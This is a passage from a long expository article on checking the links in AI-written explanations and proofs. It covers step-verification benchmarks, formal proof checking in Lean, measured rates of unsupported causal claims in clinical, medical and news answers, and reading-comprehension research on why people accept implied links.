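4. Check each inference against the earlier steps, assuming for the moment that their facts are true.
5. If an inference doesn't follow, write down the step that would make it follow. Mark it as skipped, and note whether a reasonable reader would grant it.
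6. Pass the chain only if every fact and every inference passes.

Most of this comes from *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a dataset called REVEAL. One of its examples shows why the fourth step doesn't consider whether the facts are true. A model writes that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, so Texas has the larger population. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference is correct.

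It is less clear how to score the steps after a bad inference. REVEAL leaves later inferences unjudged, ProcessBench requires only identifying the first error, and Hard2Verify marks every step that depends on a mistake as wrong. If only the third of the five links in the sales-target chain is bad, two of the three judged links are sound under REVEAL's rule, and two of five are sound under Hard2Verify's. Judging each link separately gives four of five.

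It is often reasonable to judge each link of a causal explanation separately, because a later link can be true even if an earlier one is wrong. For example, the outage lost the company orders, whatever caused it. But if one link fails, the evaluator should also record that the conclusion is unsupported, since "four out of five" makes the explanation sound much better than it is.

### What REVEAL found

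REVEAL contains 1,002 answers, with a total of 3,360 steps, from three language models of 2022 and 2023. Annotators labelled facts and inferences in separate tasks. In 77.3% of the answers, at least one step lacked full support from the Wikipedia passages provided, while only 18.5% had a logical error. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 of the unsupported steps and found that 21 were correct. The search for passages had often returned the wrong one or one that needed further reasoning.

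They then tested automatic checkers on the same steps. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Checker | Facts: supported or not | Facts: supported, contradicted or neither | Inferences: correct or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
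| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 |
| T5, trained on entailment | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that checkers are worse at judging logic than at judging whether facts are supported. All five checkers showed this pattern when they had two labels for facts, supported or not supported. When they had three labels, four of the five did worse on facts than on logic. The two-label comparison is fairer because both tasks then have two answers in similar proportions.

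The T5 model was the best at checking facts but the worst at checking inferences. The other four models tended to label inferences as correct. ALCE uses the same kind of model as the T5 checker to score citations, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a good citation checker can also judge inferences.

All four models judged whole answers better when the software combined their verdicts on individual steps than when they gave a single overall verdict. GPT-3's score rose from 35.6 to 71.9, and PaLM-2-L's from 61.9 to 76.4. These models are old, but the case for checking each step doesn't depend on their particular scores.

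### Skipped steps

A skipped step is harder to check than a false statement because there is no written claim to compare with what the checker knows. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *PRMBench*. They used GPT-4o to introduce different kinds of error into correct maths solutions, then tested 25 models and a group of people.

| Checker | Statements that contradict known facts | Missing conditions or premises |
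|---|---|---|
| People | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| o1-mini | 74.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 62.5 |

Random guessing scores about 50 overall. The people did almost as well on missing premises as on false statements, while the two models scored 10 to 13 points lower on the missing premises. Many of the models tested were process reward models, which developers train to score each step of a solution. Some accepted nearly every step. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of the sound steps but caught only 21.2% of the faulty ones.

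*Mind the Gap* (2025) formally defines a skipped step, which it calls a *thought leap*. Let V(s, t) be true when the move from step s to step t is complete. A leap exists between neighbouring steps sₖ and sₖ₊₁ if V(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) is false. Repairing the leap requires intermediate steps that make V true for every neighbouring pair from sₖ to sₖ₊₁. The task is to find the leaps and then fill them.

Filling in missing steps helps produce better training data, but an evaluator needs a record of which steps were missing. Otherwise, a model can connect the crash to the outage with plausible steps of its own, and the explanation will look sound.

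Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that models used as automatic checkers sometimes accepted a flawed proof after inventing the justification it lacked. One proof did not cover every possible case, and the checker supplied an argument for the missing ones. At other times, a checker repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it.

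One of the prompts they tested uses this habit by asking the model to repair the proof, then mark the proof as incorrect if the repair was more than trivial. The same instruction should work for ordinary explanations, and the repair gives the evaluator a draft of the missing premise.

### How well newer checkers do

Hard2Verify is stricter than ProcessBench. A step of the form "X follows from Y" gets credit only if the solution justifies Y and applies it properly. GPT-5 reached 86.5% balanced accuracy on individual steps, but 70.6% when it had to find the first error. Weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct. One process reward model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

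In Naik and colleagues' tests on whole proofs, average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27%, because it made the model reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model grading one step at a time may miss something elsewhere in the proof that resolves an apparent problem in that step.

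A checker can avoid some of this if each step comes with everything it depends on. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had a model rewrite each proof as modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The model then checked each module separately. In one example, a proof showed that a set could not contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later step took this to mean that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the condition but has mixed signs, so the later step doesn't follow. The error is easy to miss in running prose, where the two statements may be a page apart.

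On Hard2Verify, this method and a model reading the original proof each found around 90% of the errors after eight runs, but this method raised fewer false alarms. It also found more of the known mistakes in research papers. But a model rewrites the proof to produce the modules, and it can introduce or remove a gap when it does. Barkallah and colleagues include an optional step that compares the rewritten proof with the original.

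Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had a model expand every step of a proof into a more detailed argument. A step that the model can't expand may contain a gap, but it stays "open" until the model identifies a specific false statement or invalid inference. An evaluator of ordinary explanations could also mark unsupported steps as open instead of wrong, because an inference that nobody has managed to justify is not necessarily false.

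Sun tested this on 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them invalid. Reading each proof as a whole caught eight of the invalid ones. The step-by-step method caught all ten, but it also failed to verify three valid proofs. In one of these, specialists take for granted that a certain group can be represented by matrices, and the model did not assume this. The sample is tiny, but the failures are instructive because specialists in every field leave some premises unstated.

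### What graders of proofs mark down

People who grade model-written proofs have developed names for unjustified steps. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and found that the most common faults were errors of logic, including unjustified steps. Models also called crucial steps "trivial". *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) found that the main faults were violations of logic, hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs. According to *QED* (2026), models tend to pass over the hardest part of a proof with phrases such as "clearly, X holds" while explaining routine parts in too much detail.

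Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, use the term *premise smuggling* for cases where a model asserts an important claim without proof or citation, usually as if it were background knowledge. They examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. None contained a confirmed fabricated citation, but all eight depended on a claim that the model had not justified. In one proof, the model introduced a false claim as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and then reasoned correctly from it. Checking citations can't catch this kind of error because the model gives no source for the claim.

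They also built a detector that searches for phrases like "well-known" and "standard argument" and asks a model whether the claim needed support. All five claims it confirmed were real faults, but it found a fault in only four of the eight proofs. The other four contained no such phrase, and most of them applied a real theorem where its conditions didn't hold. The study is very small and used a mid-range model, so it shows that this fault can occur without fabrication but doesn't show how common it is.

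The same faults occur outside mathematics:

| Fault in a proof | What it would look like in the outage report |
|---|---|
| A crucial step called trivial | "Clearly, the crash took the website offline." |
| A hidden assumption | Nothing else failed between 09:18 and 09:20. |
| A claim presented as common knowledge | "It is well known that full disks crash databases." |
| A real result used outside its conditions | The manual does warn about full disks, but only for an older version of the software. |

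Finding faults in an explanation helps only if they affect its score. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that human graders penalise circular reasoning and unstated assumptions, whereas model graders treat a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements". A model may identify a fatal error and still award generous partial credit. Factual precision, the share of individual claims that are supported, can similarly stay high when a claim that links the others is unsupported.

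### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean, a widely used one, accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of logic from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* points out that proofs for human readers skip many obvious steps, but Lean requires every one. An author who writes "clearly" still has to supply the argument. The keyword "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof, but a proof that uses it is incomplete.

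Formalising an old proof can therefore expose gaps that experts have overlooked. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean in 24 days. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Most of the problems found were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables, and theorems printed without a condition they needed, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy.

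The most substantial one concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves the theorem in a different way. The published proof was therefore an unsupported link with a true conclusion, like the Tambora link, and it was part of one of the most celebrated proofs in mathematics.

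Lean checks the formal statement it receives, which may not be what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. Xena also reports that OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026, and that the code for about 38 of them did not state the paper's main theorem.

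A written proof may also differ from its formal version. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) warns that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The paper reports that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its written proof. The formal proof establishes the theorem it states, but it doesn't show that each inference in the written proof is sound, so an evaluator still has to check those inferences.

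### Outside mathematics

Links in history, medicine and policy are rarely deductive. Their conclusions can be false even when their premises are true. A new fact can also overturn a reasonable inference, whereas adding a premise to a proof never makes a valid step invalid. For example, a server log and a status page can make a crash a plausible cause of an outage until someone finds an expired certificate.

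One could still write the argument about the outage in Lean. The proof would have to assume a premise such as "nothing else took the website offline", because Lean cannot inspect the company's servers. Lean could then confirm that the conclusion follows. Writing out the premise is useful, but checking whether it is true requires evidence about the servers.

Uncertainty also builds up along a chain of non-deductive links, whereas valid steps from true premises lead to a true conclusion no matter how long the proof is. If a rater passes any link that is at least 90% likely, a conclusion that depends on five passing links may be only 59% likely. The rater therefore has to judge the conclusion as well as the links, ideally against evidence that bears on it directly.

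In a well-known example from medicine, people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and certain drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed the drugs to prevent deaths. A large trial in the late 1980s found that patients taking two of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo. Both original findings were true, but the missing premise, that suppressing the extra beats would save lives without causing other harm, was false.

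Raters will probably disagree about such links even more than they do about steps in a proof. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions they collected for ProcessBench, mainly because the experts could not agree on the first error. In REVEAL, whose questions are mostly about general knowledge, agreement on inferences was only 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Letting raters record how strongly the earlier steps support a link may help, for instance whether they establish it, make it likely or are merely consistent with it. A rater can then fail "the crash caused the outage" but pass "the crash may have caused the outage" on the same evidence.

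### Whether the model reasoned that way

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Checking the steps shows whether they support the answer, but not whether the model used them to reach it. Similarly, a citation is correct if the source supports the claim, but it is faithful only if the model relied on that source.

Suppose a user asks after an outage, "Was it the database again?" The model may blame the database because the question suggested it, then write five sound steps that lead to that conclusion. The argument is still sound, but it is a poor guide to how the model will explain the next outage.

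When a ProcessBench solution has faulty steps but a correct answer, the model may have reached the answer by a route it didn't write down, but a lucky guess, two errors that cancel out, or a skipped justification would look the same in the written solution.

A more direct test is to change a step and let the model continue from there. An evaluator could change the time of the crash from 09:18 to 09:25, which is after the website went offline. If the model still gives the crash as the cause, its answer probably didn't depend on that step. The evaluator should read the continuation before deciding, since the model may have corrected the altered time.

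## How often real answers contain unsupported links

Researchers planted the errors in the LoReFact and MontageLie datasets, so these can test a checker but can't show how often ordinary answers contain an unsupported link. In LoReFact, for example, 78% of the links are false. Measuring a realistic rate requires answers that a model wrote without instructions to include errors. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 checked such answers in medicine, science and news. Only the study of clinical notes gives a separate rate for unsupported causes, which is low, at about one sentence in 650.

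### Causes that nobody mentioned

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something that the transcript did not support. The study sorts these errors into four types:

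- 82 fabrications, which add information that is not in the transcript
- 56 negations, which deny a clinically relevant fact
- 33 contextual errors, which mix unrelated topics
- 20 causality errors, which guess at the cause of a condition.

A causality error might be a statement in a note that stress causes a patient's headaches, when the patient mentioned both but nobody connected them. The 20 causality errors make up 10% of all errors and occur in 0.15% of the sentences.

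The true rate of unsupported links in these notes is probably higher. The causality category covers only the causes of medical conditions, so a wrong time order would be counted in another category. Some of the contextual errors may also be bad links. Because the four counts add up to exactly 191, each faulty sentence seems to have received only one label. A sentence with an invented symptom and an invented cause would therefore count once, perhaps as a fabrication.

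The prompts probably also reduced the number of invented causes. One instructed GPT-4 not to relate causes to conditions unless the physician had, and others instructed it to include only what was in the transcript. People who ask a chatbot for an explanation want it to supply causes, so the rate in explanations could be much higher.

The 1.47% is also an average over 18 experiments with very different results. With one prompt, 25 notes contained 9 errors. In another experiment, GPT-4 turned each transcript into a list of short facts and then wrote the note from the list, and the 25 notes contained 54 errors. Perhaps the list left out how the facts were related and GPT-4 had to guess, but Asgari and colleagues compare the two experiments by how serious the errors were, not by type. The 450 notes also appear to include 25 that clinicians wrote, which had slightly more hallucinations than the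 model's, and some that a model revised from a deliberately flawed draft. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product used the first prompts they tested.

Causality errors make up 10% of the total here, while circumstantial inferences made up about 38% in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024). But circumstantial inferences are a much wider category that includes guesses about how people are related.

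### Medical claims that are links themselves

Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested a harder task. They gave AI systems 268 medical questions and had most of the systems search the web and write a paragraph summing up the evidence. The reference answers came from Cochrane reviews, in which experts assess and combine the studies on a question. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether the review supported each atomic claim, contradicted it, or did neither. In the main tests, the researchers tried to block access to the reviews so that the systems couldn't copy the answer.

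Under those conditions, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, an agent that searches for sources and writes research reports, produced 8,006 claims. The reviews supported 45.0% of them and contradicted 6.3%. The remaining 48.7% were neither supported nor contradicted, but many of those may be true, since an agent can find good evidence that a review doesn't mention. Some services that people already use did better, though they could look up the reviews. For OpenEvidence, which is aimed at clinicians, 3.0% of claims contradicted the review and 37.2% were neither supported nor contradicted. The figures for Google's AI Overview were 5.5% and 42.1%.

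All these percentages are approximate. When two doctors labelled a sample of claims, they agreed with each other 69% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini agreed with them about as often.

The study doesn't separate links from facts, and in medicine that would be hard to do. "The surgery reduces deaths" is a single atomic claim, but it also states a causal link. The judge therefore checked many links, but the results combine them with other kinds of claims, such as those about the quality of the trials. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that high-quality evidence showed that the DASH diet, an eating plan designed to lower blood pressure, was a powerful way to prevent cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane review found the evidence on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive. The diet may well lower blood pressure, but the claim that it prevents disease needs separate evidence.

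Jung and colleagues also read 20 logs of the systems' work and found failures of synthesis in 18. Some systems claimed that a treatment works when the evidence was "very uncertain", even after retrieving the Cochrane review itself. Some reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. The count of 18 combines unsupported links, such as the claims that a treatment works, with fabrications, such as the made-up effect sizes.

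An audit of research reports should also distinguish a real source that doesn't support a statement from a source that doesn't exist. This study can't show how often either occurred, because it scored claims against the Cochrane review rather than the sources the systems cited.

### Summaries that widen a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the original text. They counted three kinds of change: dropping a limit on who or what a finding applies to, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

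Six models tested in March 2025 introduced a broader conclusion than the source text's in 8% to 73% of summaries, depending on the model and the prompt. When simply asked for a summary, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this 14% of the time, ChatGPT-4o 48% and Llama 3.3 70B 71%. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, but lowered them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

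These percentages are out of 100 medical abstracts. Since 20 of the abstracts already had a broad conclusion, only summaries of the other 80 could have made the conclusion broader. The highest figure, 73 summaries, is 91% of those 80.

However, the study set a low threshold for counting a summary as broader than the original. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers, and DeepSeek's summary counted as broader partly because it used "is associated". The study checked only whether claims went beyond the original, not whether the broader claims were justified.

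Another abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change from past to present tense, but it also makes a more serious change, from an association to a cause, which their three categories don't cover.

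### Wrong causes in the news

The EBU (2025), an association of public broadcasters, ran a study with the BBC in which journalists from 22 media organisations judged more than 3,000 answers to news questions. The answers came from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in mid-2025. In 45% of them, the journalists found at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

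A companion guide, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), lists unsupported causes, wrong chronology, unjustified generalisations, faulty reasoning and fabricated facts as separate kinds of inaccuracy. It also has separate entries for sources that don't support a claim and sources that don't exist. An evaluator could use these categories to count errors by type, but the 20% and 31% figures each combine several of them.

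The guide's examples at least show that real assistants make such errors without anyone planting them. ChatGPT told a user that an escalation of American tariffs had caused the stock market crash of April 2025. The journalist who checked the answer attributed the crash to the announcement of "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April, not to the earlier escalation between the United States and its neighbours. Copilot linked Elon Musk's resignation as a presidential adviser to the public reaction to his alleged Nazi salute, but gave no evidence that the reaction had led to the resignation.

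### Why the rates cannot be pooled

| Study | Answers | Unit counted | Share unsupported | Links separated from facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Clinical notes, mostly by GPT-4 | Sentence | 1.47%, including 0.15% for causes | Yes, but only the causes of conditions |
| Jung and colleagues | Medical conclusions by o3-deep-research, reviews blocked | Atomic claim | 55.0%, including 6.3% contradicted | No |
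| Jung and colleagues | Medical conclusions by OpenEvidence | Atomic claim | 40.2%, including 3.0% contradicted | No |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Summaries of medical abstracts by six models | Summary | 8% to 73% with a newly widened conclusion | Widened scope only |
| EBU | News answers by four assistants | Answer | 20% with a major accuracy issue | No, though the guide defines them separately |

These figures can't be meaningfully averaged. Some are rates per sentence, some per atomic claim and some per whole answer, and a longer unit has more chances to contain a mistake. The tasks also differ, since a model that writes a note has everything it needs in one transcript, while an agent that answers a medical question has to find the evidence first. The threshold for counting an error ranges from a change of tense to a mistake that could materially mislead a reader. Even within medical summarisation,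 published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies.

None of these studies reports the share of links that are unsupported, which would be the most informative rate here. If one in 20 sentences in the clinical notes gave a cause, the notes would contain about 650 causal links, and the 20 unsupported ones would be 3% of them. The error rate per sentence is low partly because clinical notes don't explain much.

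### From a rate per sentence to a rate per answer

A small rate per sentence can still affect many answers. If each sentence has a probability p of containing an error, and errors occur independently, the probability that an answer of n sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The clinical notes averaged 29 sentences. With p = 0.0147, the formula gives 1 − 0.9853²⁹ ≈ 0.35, so about 35% of notes would contain at least one error. For unsupported causes alone, p is 0.0015, so about 4% of notes would contain one. At the same rate, a 100-sentence report would have about a 14% chance of containing at least one unsupported cause.

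Errors often cluster, which makes the real figure lower than the formula predicts. Jung and colleagues report the rate both per claim and per conclusion, so their results can be used to test the formula. The paragraphs by o3-deep-research averaged 30 claims, of which 6.3% contradicted the review. The formula predicts that 86% of these paragraphs would contain a contradiction, but 73% did. For GPT-5.1, with 53 claims per paragraph and a rate of 4.5%, the formula predicts 91% and the actual figure was 81%. The formula is useful for a rough estimate, but an evaluator who has the answers should count the affected ones directly.

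### Whether fabrications have fallen while bad links remain

Newer models may plausibly invent fewer facts but still join them badly. A model with a search tool can look up a date, but a link between two events may not appear in any source. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement. This fits the view but doesn't show a change over time.

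None of the four studies supports the claim, because none tracks both kinds of error across models. Asgari and colleagues tested only one model. Peters and Chin-Yee come closest, by comparing how often several models drew broad conclusions. With a simple prompt, the share of medical summaries with broad conclusions exceeded the share of abstracts with them by 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30 for GPT-4 Turbo, 45 for ChatGPT-4o and 21 for ChatGPT-4.5. So this kind of error did not steadily decline as models improved, but the study didn't count fabrications, and it ran some models through different interfaces and settings.

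The other two studies give only combined scores over time. According to *Study*, a news report in The Sofia Globe, the news assistants had improved somewhat since an earlier round of BBC research. On the medical questions, GPT-6.1 Sol reached a factual precision of 0.44 in September 2026, compared with 0.29 for GPT-5.1, on a version of the measure that also penalises contradictions. The newer model answered a different set of questions, and the scores don't show whether it invented fewer facts or drew better conclusions from the facts.

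A proper test would give the same questions to older and newer models and have raters label the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The raters would mark every fact and every link, so that the evaluator could report two rates for each model:

- fabricated facts ÷ all facts
- unsupported links ÷ all links.

The share of errors that are unsupported links also depends on how common other errors are, so it doesn't measure how often answers contain such links. If the fabrications in the clinical notes fell by half, from 82 to 41, and nothing else changed, causality errors would rise from 10% to 13% of all errors without becoming more common.

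The test would also need to be large. At the rate in the clinical notes, an evaluator would need about 31,000 sentences from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model gave half as many unsupported causes as the other, even if errors were independent. That is more than 1,000 notes per model. Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 a note, so having two doctors review each note would cost over £10,000 per model. Questions that ask for explanations would work better because their answers contain more links.

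The raters must also be able to notice both kinds of error. If newer models' fabrications were harder to spot, the fabrication rate would appear to fall even if it hadn't. If raters overlook bad links, the rate of bad links will look low for every model.

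## Why readers accept a link that is not there

Raters may overlook bad links because writers leave out many of the connections between their sentences, and readers fill them in, usually without noticing. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1970s. The studies below all used short passages, none written by an AI system, so they can suggest when a rater is likely to miss a bad link but not how often.

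### Filling the gap

Clark (1975), in *Bridging*, describes what happens when a sentence presupposes something that the listener can't find in memory. The listener has to infer it from what is there, a step he calls bridging. One of his examples is "John fell. What he did was trip on a rock." The second sentence presupposes that John did something relevant, so the listener infers that he fell because of what he did, even though neither sentence contains the word "because".

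Clark suggests that the most common bridge in stories may be the consequence, since listeners tend to take each event as following from the one before. He also proposes that listeners stop inferring once they have built the shortest bridge the speaker could have intended, meaning the one with the fewest assumptions, all of them plausible.

Clark's rule is a sensible way to work out what a speaker means, but it is a poor way to check whether the speaker is right. The shortest bridge between the database crash and the website outage two minutes later is that the crash caused the outage. A reader who follows the rule won't think of an expired certificate, because that would need an extra assumption.

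Inferring a link between two sentences takes a measurable amount of time. *Comprehension and the Given-New Contract* (Clark and Haviland, 1977) describes a 1974 experiment in which 16 people read pairs of sentences and pressed a button when they felt they had understood the second one. Some read "Horace got some beer out of the car. The beer was warm." Others read that Horace got some picnic supplies out of the car, followed by the same second sentence. Across 68 such items, readers took an average of 835 milliseconds on the second sentence when the first had mentioned the object directly, and 1,016 when they had to infer a link, such as that the picnic supplies included beer.

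Readers might have been faster only because they had just seen the word "beer". Clark and Haviland therefore ran a version in which the first sentence was "Horace was especially fond of beer", which repeats the word but doesn't put any beer in the car. Readers still took about 140 milliseconds longer on the second sentence than they did when the first sentence mentioned actual beer.

Another experiment used words like "again". People read that Larry went to a lot of parties last Christmas, and that this Christmas he got drunk again. To understand "again", they had to infer that he got drunk last Christmas too, which nobody had said. The inference took about 75 extra milliseconds. Clark and Haviland describe the beer sequences that needed a bridge as perfectly acceptable, so a reader would have little reason to ask what was missing.

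### Whether readers check what they supply

A listener can infer a connection without believing it. Clark and Haviland give the example "John is a Democrat. Bill is honest too." The listener gathers that the speaker thinks Democrats are honest, but may well disagree. So although the reading times show that people supply connections, they don't show that people accept them.

Singer, Halldorson and colleagues (1992), in *Validation of Causal Bridging Inferences in Discourse Understanding*, argued that readers test a causal bridge before they accept it. Singer and Ritchot (1996) explain this validation model with a pair of sentences in which Julie takes an aspirin and her headache goes away. According to the model, the reader does roughly the following:

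1. Tentatively connect the events. The aspirin ended the headache.
2. Work out what would have to be true for that to hold. Aspirin relieves headaches.
3. Compare this premise with what they already know.
4. Accept the connection if the two agree.

To test the model, Singer and colleagues had people read that Dorothy poured a bucket of water on a bonfire and the fire went out. In a control version, she only put the bucket down beside the fire. People were then asked whether water puts out fires, and they answered faster after the version in which the water was the cause. Both versions mention water and fire, so the words alone don't explain the difference.

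*Causal Bridging Inferences* (Singer, 1993) added sequences with the wrong outcome, such as water making the fire hotter. *Comprehending consistent and inconsistent causal text sequences* (Singer, 1996) reports that people again answered faster after these than after a control sequence in which one event merely followed the other. They had apparently thought of the relevant fact even when the text contradicted it, as a reader who was checking would. But everybody knows that water puts out fires, so the experiments don't show what readers do when they lack the fact they need.

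### Passing over "because"

*Causal Inferences and World Knowledge*, by Noordman, Vonk and colleagues, reviews experiments on that case, including a set that Noordman, Vonk and Kempff published in 1992. Participants read short factual texts on subjects they didn't know well. A text about spray cans included the sentence "Chlorine compounds make good propellants, because they react with almost no other substance." The "because" holds only if a propellant must not react with the product in the can.

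Some readers saw that premise stated in an earlier sentence, while others read a version that left it out. If readers worked out the missing premise as they read, they should have taken longer than those who were given it, but the difference was only 114 milliseconds and not statistically significant. After the text, people judged whether a statement of the premise was correct. Those who hadn't read it earlier took about 300 milliseconds longer, which suggests that they were working it out for the first time.

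Failing to find a difference is weak evidence by itself, since the experiment might have been too small or too noisy to detect one. The later experiments make the result more convincing because a difference appeared when readers had a reason to think about the link. The table gives average reading times in milliseconds, which are comparable within a row but not always between rows, because the texts and the passages timed varied.

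| Readers and task | Premise stated | Premise left out | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar topic, reading to understand | 3,807 | 3,921 | No |
| Unfamiliar topic, with a question about the link | 4,700 | 5,411 | Yes |
| Unfamiliar topic, with a question about something else | 4,243 | 4,014 | No |
| Unfamiliar topic, checking each sentence for consistency | 5,478 | 6,093 | Yes |
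| Economics, expert readers | 3,027 | 3,449 | Yes |
| Economics, other readers | 3,734 | 3,845 | No |

Seeing a question about the link before the text, even one as simple as "How do spray cans work?", was enough to make readers work out the premise. A question about a later part of the text did not have this effect.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the premise with its opposite. The text said that propellants must combine with the product in the can, but also that chlorine compounds make good propellants because they hardly react with anything. When people were asked to read the texts and look for improvements, 76% didn't notice the contradiction. When people were warned that a text might contain an inconsistency, 45% still missed it.

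This experiment is probably the closest of these to a rater's job. A rater who has to judge "overall quality" is in much the same position as the first group. The task was easier than a rater's in one way, because the text itself contained the evidence against the link. In an ordinary answer, that evidence is usually in another document or nowhere.

### How familiarity may reconcile the two results

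Singer's readers seem to check causal links, while Noordman's pass over them. The obvious difference is the subject matter. Readers can test the premise behind a link only if they already know something relevant, and nearly everyone knows that water puts out fire, while few people know what makes a good propellant.

The experiments on economics test this explanation by giving the same texts to experts, who were advanced doctoral students in economics, and to doctoral students in subjects such as psychology and linguistics. One sentence read that American exports had declined because rising inflation impaired the country's competitive position, which leaves out the premise that a weaker competitive position reduces exports. On a seven-point scale, the two groups were about equally familiar with the concepts in the texts (6.05 and 5.95), but the experts knew the relations between them much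 better (6.22 against 3.91). Only the experts slowed down significantly when the text left out the premise.

To judge an answer that links inflation to exports, a rater needs to know how the two are related. A rater who only recognises every term in the answer may still feel qualified to judge it.

Motivation could also explain part of the result. When the experts later judged the premise itself, they again took longer if the text had left it out. Noordman and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that the experts treated the judgement as a challenge to their expertise. If so, experts may check more links partly because they care more about the subject. Familiarity still better explains why the two lines of research disagree, but none of these experiments completely separates familiarity from interest.

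### What the wording does

Cozijn, Noordman and Vonk (2011), in *Propositional integration and world-knowledge inference*, distinguish two things a reader can do with "because". The reader can register that the second clause gives a cause or reason for the first, and can also derive the general rule that links the two and check it against what they know. A reader can do the first without the second, and will then think the text has explained something.

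Even on familiar subjects, a connective such as "because" seems to affect whether readers infer the general claim that links two clauses. In one experiment, people read that Mr Smith was late because there was a traffic jam, or read the same two clauses without "because". They spent 512 milliseconds on the end of the sentence with the connective and 448 without it. In a second experiment, readers who had seen "because" were also quicker to confirm that traffic jams cause delays. Noordman and colleagues conclude that readers make the inference during reading only if a connective prompts them to.

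That conclusion is hard to square with the bonfire experiments, in which Singer's readers drew on their knowledge of water and fire without any connective. Perhaps people read a pair of sentences more carefully than a seven-sentence story. If Noordman and colleagues are right about longer texts, though, an explicit "because" at least prompts readers who know the subject to check the link. The sentence that made Isaiah Thomas sound like a Grizzlies player only implied its link, so nothing would prompt those readers to question it.

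People are also more likely to miss an error in what a sentence presents as already known than in what it presents as new. Clark and Haviland describe a 1974 experiment by Hornby, who read people a sentence and then showed them a picture for a twentieth of a second. If the picture showed a girl petting a cat, "It is the boy who is petting the cat" would be wrong about what it presents as new, and "It is the girl who is petting the dog" would be wrong about what it presents as already known. People overlooked 39% of the first kind of error and 72% of the second.

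Hornby's readers had almost no time to look, so the percentages don't carry over to raters. But a writer can present a causal link as new information, as in "The crash caused the outage," or as already settled, as in "The outage caused by the crash lost the company a day of orders." A rater who reads the second sentence will probably check the lost orders instead of the link.

### Remembering an implied claim as a stated one

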